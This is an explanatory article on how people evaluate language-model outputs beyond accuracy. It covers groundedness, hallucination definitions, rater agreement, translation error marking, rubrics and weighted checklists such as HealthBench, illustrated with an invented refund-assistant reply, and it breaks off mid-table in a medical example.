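# Human evaluation of generative model outputs beyond accuracy

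## What reviewers judge beyond accuracy

Human evaluators of generative models, mostly large language models, read the models' responses and judge how good they are. Developers can score some responses automatically by comparing each with a stored correct answer, but this comparison often does not show whether a response meets the user's need, is supported by its source documents, or is written in a way that suits the reader. Developers ask people to judge these qualities, ideally before wide release.

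Teams disagree about how to organise evaluation. Some pay raters to apply a rubric (written scoring instructions). Others rely on colleagues who try the product for an afternoon and report what bothers them. Many now prompt a second language model to judge the outputs. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) that this method appeared in more research papers on text generation in 2025 than human evaluation did. Whichever method a team picks, it must first decide what its judges should look for.

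### One answer, several faults

In an invented example, a shop's only refund rule is that customers must claim within 30 days and enclose the receipt. A customer tells the shop's chat assistant that her husband has just died, that the coat she bought him is still in its bag, and that she would like her money back. The assistant replies: "Great news, returns are easy! Just send us your claim within 30 days and the money will be in your account in five working days!"

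A reviewer who checks this reply against the policy will find the 30 days there and may well pass it. But the reply doesn't mention that a receipt is required, so the customer could follow it exactly and still have her claim refused. It also promises five working days, which the policy doesn't mention, and inappropriately greets a new widow with "Great news". Whoever fixes the assistant needs a separate record of each fault, which a single right-or-wrong mark can't provide, because a missing condition, an invented promise and a misjudged greeting probably have different causes.

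A reply that opened with condolences and gave the steps in a different order might share hardly any words with the reference answer and still be better. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from Tufts University and the US Army's Soldier Center, gives this as a main reason for keeping people in the process, because they can recognise that a question has several valid answers and notice when the tone doesn't suit the audience.

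*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) shows more exactly where right-or-wrong marking stops working. It sorts qualities into three types. Correctness qualities depend on errors that a rater can count, such as misspellings, so a perfect output can be defined in advance as one with no errors. Goodness qualities also range from worse to better, but perfection can't be defined in advance. A text without a single clumsy phrase might still read more fluently with a different word. Features, such as formality, have no better end until someone specifies the situation. Formality is welcome in a contract but odd in a message to a friend. Right-or-wrong marking therefore suits correctness qualities but is of little use for goodness qualities and features.

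### The qualities one at a time

Relevance is how far an answer addresses what the user asked and needs. The refund reply is fairly relevant, since the customer wanted to know how to get her money back and most of the reply is about that. A completely false answer can still be completely relevant. In the rating protocol in *ragR* (2026), a paper on a software package for assessing question-answering systems, annotators therefore judge relevance separately from both factual correctness and support in the sources.

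An answer is complete if it includes everything the user needs from the available information. Leaving out the receipt is a failure of completeness, usually called an omission. Belz and her co-authors define absence of omissions for tasks where the output should convey all of the input and nothing else, as when a program turns weather data into a written forecast. A chat answer doesn't need to convey everything in its sources. If the shop's policy also had a paragraph on gift cards, leaving it out would help the customer. A rater therefore needs a rule for which omissions count, and a reasonable one here is to count those that could cause the customer's claim to fail.

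Groundedness requires sources, which most assistants of this kind get through retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. It then adds them to the prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. An answer is grounded to the extent that the passages support each of its statements.

The promise of payment in five working days fails this test even if the shop always does pay in five working days. The *ragR* annotators had this same instruction, to judge support only by the supplied text and ignore general truth. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which ten student annotators scored machine-written podcast dialogue from 1 to 5 against a source document and were told to penalise plausible claims that the document did not contain. A 5 required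 explicit support for every claim, and a 3 meant some connection to the source along with unsupported additions. The refund reply would get about a 3. However, a 1 could mean either that the dialogue contradicted the document or that it was unrelated to it, so the scale mixes relevance with groundedness.

How the rater divides the answer into statements also affects the score. The *ragR* protocol has one measure that checks a reference answer against the retrieved text, and it tells annotators to mark a compound statement as wholly unsupported if an important part of it lacks support. Under that rule, a rater who treats the refund reply as one statement would mark the correct 30-day deadline as unsupported along with the payment promise, while a rater who splits it in two would mark only the promise as unsupported.

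Factual accuracy is whether the statements in an answer are true. A rater can check whether the payment promise is grounded using only the policy, but someone has to ask the accounts department to check whether it is accurate. A grounded statement can also be false. If the shop shortened its deadline to 14 days last week and nobody updated the policy document, the 30-day statement is still grounded but no longer true.

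Tone is the manner of an answer, including its warmth, formality and confidence, judged against the reader and the situation. Even if the refund reply had every fact right, included the receipt and left out the promise, its exclamation marks would still be inappropriate. Belz and her co-authors cite an evaluation of computer-written medical updates for parents of premature babies, in which parents rated from 1 to 5 how well each text took account of their emotional state, a judgement that no document could have supplied.

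### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, in its plainest sense, is a statement presented as fact that neither the sources nor real-world evidence supports. The five-day promise is a hallucination by that definition if the shop takes three weeks to pay, but only ungrounded if the shop does pay in five days. Many researchers define the term differently, so a reported hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

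Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how definitions of the term multiplied. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Summarisation researchers extended it to any passage the source did not support, even if it was true, and later work on general question answering used it for fluent but false claims about the world. Suppose a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher may not, because it is true.

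Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two rules formally. Both involve splitting an answer into separate claims and comparing these with a reference. Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if any claim lacks support in the reference. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination only if the reference contradicts a claim or if some specific claim, such as a date or a number, is untrue. The rules give the same verdict on a correct answer with nothing added, on a correct answer with a false detail, and on an answer whose core is wrong. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, such as a true payment promise. When the researchers compared automated labels with human ones on 900 question-and-answer pairs, labelling methods built on the faithfulness rule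 erred mostly by flagging answers that a human annotator, looking for falsehoods, had passed.

Valjakka and colleagues object to the faithfulness rule in tests meant to measure truth, but accept it for systems that answer from supplied documents. They do not rank the rules. The shop has good reason to want the faithfulness rule. If the policy was all the model had to go on, its promise was correct only by luck, and would become false if the accounts department changed its schedule. The drawback is that strict raters will also penalise harmless and useful additions, such as a true remark that the shop is open on Sundays.

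One solution is to record both whether a passage is supported by the sources and whether it is true. The annotators of RAGTruth, a public collection of answers written from sources, marked each unsupported passage and separately tagged those that were true. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026), which uses 900 of these answers, counts the true passages as unsupported in its main analysis and includes a second analysis without them. Readers can then see how much the result depends on this choice.

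Researchers disagree again over hedging. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a "highly confident tone" in its description of hallucination. In *Halluscoring 2026*, Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in detecting hallucinations in Arabic that combined two datasets with different rules. For the first dataset, annotators labelled a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty as an error, not a hallucination. For the second, a response was a hallucination if it contained any incorrect, fabricated, unsupported or misleading claim, even if its main conclusion was right, and the guidelines as described make no exception for doubt. If the assistant had written "I think payment takes about five working days, but I'm not certain", and the correct answer was three weeks, the two sets of annotators could have labelled the sentence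 differently. The organisers nonetheless pooled both datasets to train systems for one of the competition's two tasks.

To end the confusion, Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state what they take as the reference for truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false one makes the answer a hallucination. They treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and their definition covers the second only if it includes something testable, such as a probability of 70%. The scheme clearly makes evaluators' assumptions easier to track, but it does not settle the refund case by itself. If the policy is the reference, the payment promise is unknown and therefore not a hallucination, unless the evaluator also assumes that the policy is complete and that anything it omits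 is false. Someone still has to decide whether to make that assumption and write the decision into the instructions.

### Different names for the same quality

The dispute over hallucination is a recent example of long-standing confusion about what human evaluations measure. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 that reported human evaluations of text-generating systems. The papers used 204 names for the qualities they measured, but when the team worked out what raters had actually judged, they found 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone referred to 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities. Just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they assessed, and the papers omitted the question put to raters for 311 of 478 individual evaluations. Even after the team had settled on a procedure,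 they needed an average of 25 to 30 minutes to read each paper.

QCET, the taxonomy that supplied the three types of quality above, grew out of that review. It has 111 end categories, each with a standard name and a definition in the form "A better system produces…". *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a second publication of the same work, gives 114, drawn from 933 evaluation experiments. Each category has a type, a frame of reference (what the rater must compare the output against) and an aspect (form, content or both). The qualities in the refund case correspond roughly to QCET's categories as follows.

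| Quality | Closest QCET category | What the rater holds the answer up against | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance to Input | The customer's question | Goodness |
| Completeness | Absence of Omissions | The retrieved policy | Correctness |
| Groundedness | Absence of Additions | The retrieved policy | Correctness |
| Factual accuracy | Factual Truth | The world | Correctness |
| Tone, as fit to the situation | Appropriateness | The customer and her circumstances | Goodness |
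| Tone, as formality | Formality/Informality | Nothing beyond the answer | Feature |

Few product teams will want 111 categories. They will get more use from the way Belz and colleagues categorise each evaluation, which is by the question the raters answered and not by its label. One team had reported scores for "naturalness" after asking raters whether a native speaker could have produced each sentence. That question measures resemblance to a native speaker, whereas naturalness also depends on context. An enquiry about an overdrawn bank account can be flawless English but would still be unnatural in the middle of a recipe. A team makes the same mistake if it asks raters whether the refund reply is "good" and reports the result as groundedness.

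### Recording judgements and measuring agreement

Raters record what they find in three main formats. They can score each answer on a scale, as the podcast annotators did, compare two answers and choose the better one, or mark the faulty passages in the text. A rater marking the refund reply would underline "five working days" and perhaps "Great news". Scoring outputs one at a time was the most common of these formats in the papers that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. Of the 478 evaluations, 207 used it and 72 ranked outputs against each other.

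Whatever the format, a team will want to know whether a second rater would have reached the same verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two raters agree, and it flatters them badly when faults are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

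kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers and each flags 10 as containing a hallucination, with 5 answers flagged by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 90%. If each had placed 10 flags at random, both would flag a given answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each rater had instead flagged 50 answers, with 45 flagged by both, observed agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Valjakka and colleagues report a similar kappa, 0.81, for two annotators labelling hallucinations.

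A kappa of 0.44 can mean that one rater is careless, or that both are careful but disagree about how to score a true but unsupported promise. In the second case, adding a sentence to the rubric will help more than bringing in a new rater. A high kappa does not prove that the raters measured the right thing, because, as *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out, a procedure can be reliable and still invalid. For example, two raters who check only the 30-day deadline will agree perfectly about the refund reply, and both will pass it.

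## The case for trained raters scoring each quality separately

People who favour this method hold that quality has several parts and that trained raters with a good rubric can measure each one. They argue that a single score hides which part failed. An overall score of 3 out of 5, like a single right-or-wrong mark, doesn't show whether the refund assistant invented a payment date or was tactless to a widow.

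Machine translation researchers have used human judges since the 1960s and developed much of the method. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ask raters to record the faults in a translation, arguing that anyone who scores one is implicitly relying on the faults they noticed. With that record, a team can decide later how much each kind of fault should count and recalculate the scores without anyone rereading the texts.

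*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of automatic scores hiding a fault. The researchers had several models translate 3,277 documents and kept the version of each that ranked best on two automatic quality metrics. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The researchers found them by checking the language separately. A rater who reads Kazakh would be unlikely to make that mistake, but a rater who gives only one overall score could easily let fluency make up for an invented detail.

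*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* also argues that a rubric often makes raters more consistent because it replaces a vague overall impression with narrower judgements about things they can observe. When two raters disagree about whether the refund reply is "good", either rater may be wrong, or the word may be too vague. They can settle a disagreement about whether the policy mentions five working days by reading the policy.

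### From a list of qualities to a set of scores

A team starts by choosing which qualities to rate, and a sensible test for each is whether a low score would lead anyone to act. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for an assistant that answers Fitbit users' questions about their own sleep, exercise and heart data. Google grouped the qualities under safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, and turned each into short questions with fixed answers. For safety, clinicians assumed that the user would believe the answer and act on it, then rated how severe and how likely any resulting harm would be.

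The "prompt adherence" item in Google's guidelines has the kind of mismatch between label and question that Belz and colleagues describe. Raters judge whether the assistant gave a recommendation that could improve the user's health or knowledge, which it could do while ignoring the request.

Next the team describes what each score means. Freitag and colleagues used a seven-point scale for some of their ratings, on which a 4 meant that a translation kept most of the meaning and might have some grammar mistakes, and a 2 meant that it lost significant parts and might have poor grammar. A translation with perfect meaning and terrible grammar has no obvious place on that scale, because each description covers two qualities at once. A rubric for the refund assistant could avoid this by describing groundedness and tone separately:

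| Score | Groundedness | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The policy supports every statement | Acknowledges the customer's loss and stays plain and calm |
| 3 | The policy supports the main instruction but not every added detail | Polite, but could have gone to any customer |
| 1 | The policy does not support the main instruction | Likely to hurt or offend this customer |

The original refund reply would get 3 for groundedness and 1 for tone.

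A rubric usually needs revision once raters try it, so the team runs a trial round first. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave nine full-time raters between 50 and 100 outputs for each kind of task and required a written reason for every rating. The researchers read the reasons to find common mistakes, explained these to the raters and rewrote the instructions. Written reasons are useful because two raters can give the same score on different grounds, which would look like agreement from the scores alone. The raters also collected cases they found hard to judge. The researchers decided how to rate these and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

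The team then discusses the answers the raters disagreed on. Suppose one rater marks down the refund reply for calling returns "easy" when that isn't in the policy, and another accepts the word as ordinary sales language. The team has to decide whether such phrases count as statements, write the decision into the rubric and have the raters try again. Sometimes a trial reveals that a category is missing. After their trial, Freitag and colleagues added one for translations too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors.

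For the main round, the team hides which system wrote each answer. Freitag and colleagues did this and also showed each rater the documents and systems in a different random order, so no system benefited from always coming first. They had three professional translators rate each segment, usually a sentence, and averaged their scores. Rashkin and colleagues used five raters and took the majority verdict.

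Disagreements between raters sometimes need more than a majority vote or an average. Google's clinical raters settled theirs in live discussion. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends expert review or an outside check when raters disagree about something verifiable and dangerous, such as whether two drugs are safe together. For subjective qualities, it recommends keeping the disagreement in the results. If three raters find a condolence message kind and two find it intrusive, the team learns more from the split than from the average.

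Raters' standards also change as they work, sometimes for the better. For Rashkin and colleagues, a lead on the rating team checked samples of finished work. On summaries, the share of ratings that passed rose from 67% in the first batch to 100% in the fourth, although the first sample was only a handful of ratings. A team can test for drift more directly by slipping answers from the first week into later batches and comparing the scores.

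### The attribution test

Rashkin and colleagues designed their two-stage procedure to measure groundedness, which they call attribution to identified sources. The rater first sees the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all the information in the answer is understandable. If it is, the rater sees the source and says whether it supports all of that information. To decide, the rater puts "according to the source" in front of the answer and asks whether the result is accurate.

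Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant how to return a coat and claim her money, and it replies, "You must send it within 30 days, and we'll pay you within five working days." The rater should stop at the first stage, because "it" could mean the coat or the claim. A rater who could see the policy would probably realize that the deadline applies to claims and forgive the ambiguity, but the customer doesn't have the policy. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source at this stage to keep raters strict.

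Changing "it" to "your claim" lets the sentence pass the first stage. The rater then tries the longer version: "According to the refund policy, customers must send their claim within 30 days, and the shop will pay them within five working days." The policy supports only the first half, so the whole sentence fails. It might still fail without the promise of payment, because the instructions also tell raters to fail a statement that misleads by leaving out important context. The team would have to decide in its trial round whether leaving out the receipt is misleading in this way.

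A sentence such as "He was 25" can't be understood without a conversation that identifies the person and the date. Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition therefore applies the test to a paraphrase that means the same thing without the conversation, such as "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The sentence is attributable if an ordinary listener would agree with the paraphrase when it is prefaced by "according to these passages". The listener can work out the age if the passages give Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, so they needn't contain the paraphrase word for word.

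Raters also judged whole summaries, because two sentences that are each supported by the source can together give a false account, for instance by reversing the order of events.

Raters applied the test fairly consistently. Across four datasets, agreement on the second stage ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. Agreement on whether a text was understandable fell to 0.46 for news summaries, whose clipped style leaves much vague.

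Separate scores can also show why a model's answers fail. Rashkin and colleagues tested several versions of a small language model on 200 questions. One version had the source document but no training for the task. Raters could understand only 43% of its answers, but found that the source supported 83% of those. Another version had the training but never saw the document. Raters could understand 58% of its answers, but found support for only 25% of those. A single pass rate, counting answers that were both understandable and supported, would be about 36% for the first version and 15% for the second. That would rank them but not show that the first needs to write more clearly and the second needs the document. A version with both the training and the document scored 99% for understandability and 88% for support.

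An answer can score high on attribution and still be dull or useless. On news articles, a system that copied sentences from the source scored 99%, while summaries taken from the journalists' own highlights scored 54%. A company that tracked only attribution might end up with an assistant that responds to bereaved people by pasting in paragraphs of policy.

### Marking errors and weighing them

Translation researchers often have raters mark each faulty passage. Freitag and colleagues adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework developed in European Union research projects. Their raters highlighted errors and gave each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a hopelessly garbled segment. Raters could also mark something as a matter of taste,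 which carried no penalty. If a segment had more than five errors, they marked only the five worst.

Suppose a German notice tells customers to submit refund claims within 30 days, and the English version reads: "Please submit your refund application within 13 days ." One rater marks "13" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "application" as a minor terminology error because shops say "claim" (1 point), and the stray space as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. A second rater marks only the number, for 5. A third marks all three but considers "application" misleading enough to be a major error, for 10.1. The segment's score is the average of the three totals, about 7.1, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

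The weights are open to challenge. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. That is a good reason for ranking systems, but it has little to do with the consequences of an error. Translations that said "300 days" and "13 days" would both get 5 points, although the first could make the customer lose her refund and the second would only make her hurry. The researchers left out a "critical" severity because its meaning depends too much on the situation, but a shop knows its own situation and could add it back.

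The method changed the rankings in an established competition. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has people judge competing translation systems. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate selected entries from 2020. WMT's raters had placed one human translation from English to German, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten, behind every machine system. The professionals who marked errors placed it third, behind only the other two human translations. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

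However, much of the benefit seems to come from using professional translators rather than from marking errors. Another group of professional translators used the plain seven-point scale and ranked the systems in mostly the same order. Error marking gave more detail about why each system ranked where it did, and Freitag and colleagues expect that detail to matter more as systems get closer in quality.

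Raters often disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human marking on the same translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. The overlap between the marked passages reached an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks and 0 means none in common. One rater's highlights therefore can't be relied on as a complete list of faults. Averages over many documents are steadier. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, each rater's average stayed within roughly 20% of the group's for English to German, and 30% for Chinese to English.

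WMT has since moved to a hybrid method called Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark major and minor errors, then choose an overall score themselves instead of having a formula calculate it from the marks. WMT (2025) describes the score as a direct assessment "primed by the act of annotating precise error spans". Marking the errors is partly meant to make raters read closely before scoring. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used this method for all but two language pairs, which kept MQM.

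WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation for its next round, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Contrastive ESA*, using English-to-Japanese translations from 12 models. Raters still marked errors and gave each translation a score from 0 to 100, but they worked faster and their scores were less noisy than when they saw one translation at a time. WMT's practice keeps the record of faults that supporters of separate scoring want, but lets raters decide how those faults affect the overall score.

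### What rubrics and training did at Google

Winslow and colleagues tested how much the preparation helps by comparing raters who had detailed guidelines with raters who had none. Median agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 with guidelines and 0.05, barely above chance, without them.

They then randomly assigned raters to three groups. The first had only the guidelines, the second also had a training document with definitions and worked examples, and the third had all of this plus practice tests with immediate feedback. Median agreement in the three groups was 0.22, 0.32 and 0.80. Both trained groups agreed significantly more than the group with guidelines alone.

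The large difference between the practice-test and document groups was not statistically significant. Judging from the published statistics, there were only 15 reliability values across all three groups, so the medians could easily mislead. The 0.22 for guidelines alone is also hard to reconcile with the 0.75 in the other comparison, which suggests that agreement depended heavily on something besides the guidelines, perhaps the questions or the people. The experiments give good reason to write guidelines and train raters, but only weak reason to prefer practice tests, which Google chose, over documents.

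### Clinicians and a model answer the same patients

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) applied separate scoring to diabetes counselling. They built 12 cases, each combining a real, anonymous record from a glucose sensor with an invented patient. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each answered 12 patient questions on each of two cases. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions, using text retrieved from medical guidelines and patient education material.

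The same six clinicians then rated the 288 answers, with the sources hidden. Three of them rated each answer, and none rated their own. They scored six qualities from 1 to 5, including actionability (clear and feasible next steps) and personalisation (using the details of the case). They also raised a safety flag if an answer needed revision or was plainly unsafe.

| Quality | Model's mean score | Clinicians' mean score | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three raters averaged |
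|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.102 | 0.254 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.219 | 0.457 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.214 | 0.449 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| Overall | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.272 | 0.529 |

The model did better on every quality, with the largest gap on empathy. Its answers averaged 211 words, compared with 73, but Guo and colleagues found no evidence that length explained the overall difference.

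The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which show roughly how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers rather than from the raters. The experts agreed more about empathy than about clinical accuracy. This may be partly because most answers scored well on accuracy, which leaves few real differences to detect.

Averaging several raters helps, at a rate that a standard formula predicts. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

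k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For accuracy, three raters give a reliability of 3 × 0.087 / (1 + 2 × 0.087), or about 0.22, as in the table. To reach 0.8, the study would have needed 42 clinicians per answer for accuracy and nine for empathy.

The overall figure of 0.272 also overstates how well the raters agreed on individual answers, because it includes the gap between the model and the clinicians. Among the clinicians' answers alone, the reliability of one rater was 0.045. The raters agreed that the model's answers were generally better, but they hardly agreed on which of their colleagues' answers were better than others. The 432 ratings on each side still give a fairly precise estimate of the average gap, 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87), but a team couldn't use them to pick out the individual answers that need fixing.

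Hiding the sources didn't work well either. When raters guessed who had written an answer, they were right 87.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have scored answers differently because they admired the model's style or expected it to be thorough.

The safety flag shows the benefit of keeping one quality out of the average. Raters flagged about 10% of ratings on each side, including three major concerns per side, which could not be seen from the model's mean score of 4.37. But written comments were optional, and raters explained only 23 of the 88 flags. Of those comments, 20 concerned the model's answers, and most of the 20 were about who qualifies for a class of diabetes drugs under National Health Service weight criteria. The two sides may therefore have had different problems despite nearly identical flag counts. Requiring a reason for every flag would have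 helped show whether they did.

Guo and colleagues also had to clarify two of the qualities during rating, and a trial round is meant to catch this kind of ambiguity before the scores count. They told raters not to mark down a good explanation for lacking next steps when the question didn't call for any, and to judge guideline adherence by good practice even if the answer cited no guideline.

### Cost, fatigue and leakage

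Opponents say this approach is too expensive. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' project, raters needed 73 seconds for each chat answer and 264 for each news summary. With five raters per item, 200 chat answers take about 20 hours and 200 summaries about 73 hours, not counting time to train the raters or check their work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of translation systems required 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, all from professional translators.

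Supporters reply that practice and planning bring the cost down. In the main rating of chat answers, the time raters needed fell from 137 seconds at the start to 73. Freitag and colleagues found that a fixed budget goes further if raters judge three consecutive sentences from each of many documents instead of long stretches of a few, and if they see the same sentences from every system. Teams can also save the most expensive raters for questions that need them, as Google did when it had clinicians rate safety and generalists rate helpfulness. Even with these savings, the method is too expensive to use on every small change to a product.

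Fatigue is a related worry because a rubric requires several decisions per answer. Each clinician in the diabetes study rated 144 answers on average, giving each one six scores, a safety flag and a guess at its author. That comes to 1,152 judgements per clinician. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends short sessions, random order and monitoring for drift. Random order keeps fatigue from always affecting the same system's ratings, though it doesn't reduce the fatigue itself. A shorter rubric probably helps more, and the yes-or-no questions that Rashkin and colleagues used also reduce the effort.

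The most serious objection is that the scores may not be independent. A rater who likes an answer's kind tone may also give it a higher mark for accuracy without noticing, which psychologists call the halo effect. The model's lead on all six qualities in the diabetes study could mean that its answers were better on each one, or that raters liked its manner and scored the other qualities higher as a result. Because each clinician gave all six scores to the same answer, the results fit either explanation.

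The usual remedy is to rate one quality at a time, in separate passes through the answers. A shop could have one rater compare the refund reply with the policy and another, who never sees the policy, judge how it would sound to a widow. The first rater would still see "Great news", so the separation is incomplete, and the shop would have to pay two people to read every answer.

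## The case for yes-or-no checklists

A rater who scores the refund reply from 1 to 5 for groundedness has to find its unsupported statements and then decide how bad they are together. With a checklist, the rater only answers yes-or-no questions about the statements, such as whether the policy supports the payment date. Supporters say such questions are quicker to answer than a scale and less open to the halo effect.

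Teams use "checklist" to mean either a set of questions about each answer (an output checklist) or a set of steps that a team must complete before wide release (a release checklist). One release step might be confirming that the policy document is current. The two kinds catch different faults. For example, if the policy document is out of date, every answer can pass an output checklist that relies on it, but the release checklist would catch the mistake.

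### From a quality to a list of questions

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for writing checklists that model judges use to evaluate outputs. Most of the procedure would work for human judges too. Someone first divides a quality into narrower parts, such as formatting, grammar, completeness and readability for the fluency of a summary. They then write a question for each part, worded so that "yes" is always the better answer. A language model suggests related and more specific questions, so a question about spelling might lead to one about the spelling of names. A final pass removes duplicates and questions that belong to a different quality. Lee and colleagues had people choose the parts because models working alone tended to confuse qualities such as coherence and fluency.

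The wording of the questions also matters. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which presents a test of assistants that work with patient records, includes rules for writing them. One rule is to name the actual value. "Cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better than "mentions the creatinine value" because an answer with the wrong number would pass the second. Another rule requires a question, for decisions that affect safety, to check that the answer makes no dangerous recommendation.

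A short list for the refund assistant could look like this:

| Quality | Question | Refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the policy support every deadline in the answer? | Yes |
| Groundedness | Does the policy support every step the customer is told to take? | Yes |
| Groundedness | Does the policy support every promise about payment? | No |
| Tone | Does the answer acknowledge the customer's loss? | No |
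| Tone | Does the answer avoid celebratory phrases such as "Great news"? | No |
| Tone | Does the answer use words the customer will understand? | Yes |

The usual score is the share of answers that are "yes". The refund reply gets 2 out of 3 for groundedness and 1 out of 3 for tone. It scored 3 and 1 out of 5 on the rubric in the previous section, which is much the same result, but the checklist also records which statement failed. If 40 of 200 replies fail the payment question, the team knows what to fix first.

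If every "yes" counts equally, a team that writes six questions about spelling and one about invented promises gives spelling six times the weight without having decided to. Some methods therefore weight the questions. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes one, RocketEval, which reweights the items before producing a final score.

The list above also doesn't catch the missing receipt, since it has no question about completeness. The team could add one: "Does the answer tell the customer to enclose the receipt?" Raters easily overlook omissions, especially in a fluent answer, and this question makes them check for the receipt.

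### When one "no" matters more than the total

Suppose the shop's list has grown to 20 questions. One reply doesn't mention the receipt but passes the other 19 questions, so it scores 0.95. Another mentions the receipt but is wordy, repeats the deadline and uses a stiff phrase, so it passes 17 and scores 0.85. The first reply scores higher, although a customer who follows it could lose her refund.

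The shop can fix this by making the receipt question mandatory. A reply that fails a mandatory item fails the whole checklist, however well it does on the rest. The first reply now fails and the second passes with 0.85. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, similarly gives the lowest score to any assistant that misses emergency symptoms or invents patient data.

A team can't make every question mandatory, because raters make mistakes. Suppose a checklist has five mandatory questions and a rater wrongly marks "no" on each 3% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a good answer passes all five is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%, so the team would reject about 14% of its good answers. Mandatory questions should therefore be few, serious and easy to verify. The receipt question meets these criteria, but a question about whether the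 condolences sound sincere probably doesn't.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the method on a large scale to conversations about health, with a separate checklist for each conversation. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 unique criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria each.

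A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergency medicine and global health. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the answer follows instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks which criteria each answer meets.

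Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The score is the points earned divided by the points available:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a high fever. The physicians' list has four criteria:

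| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 |
| Lists other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests giving the baby aspirin | −8 |

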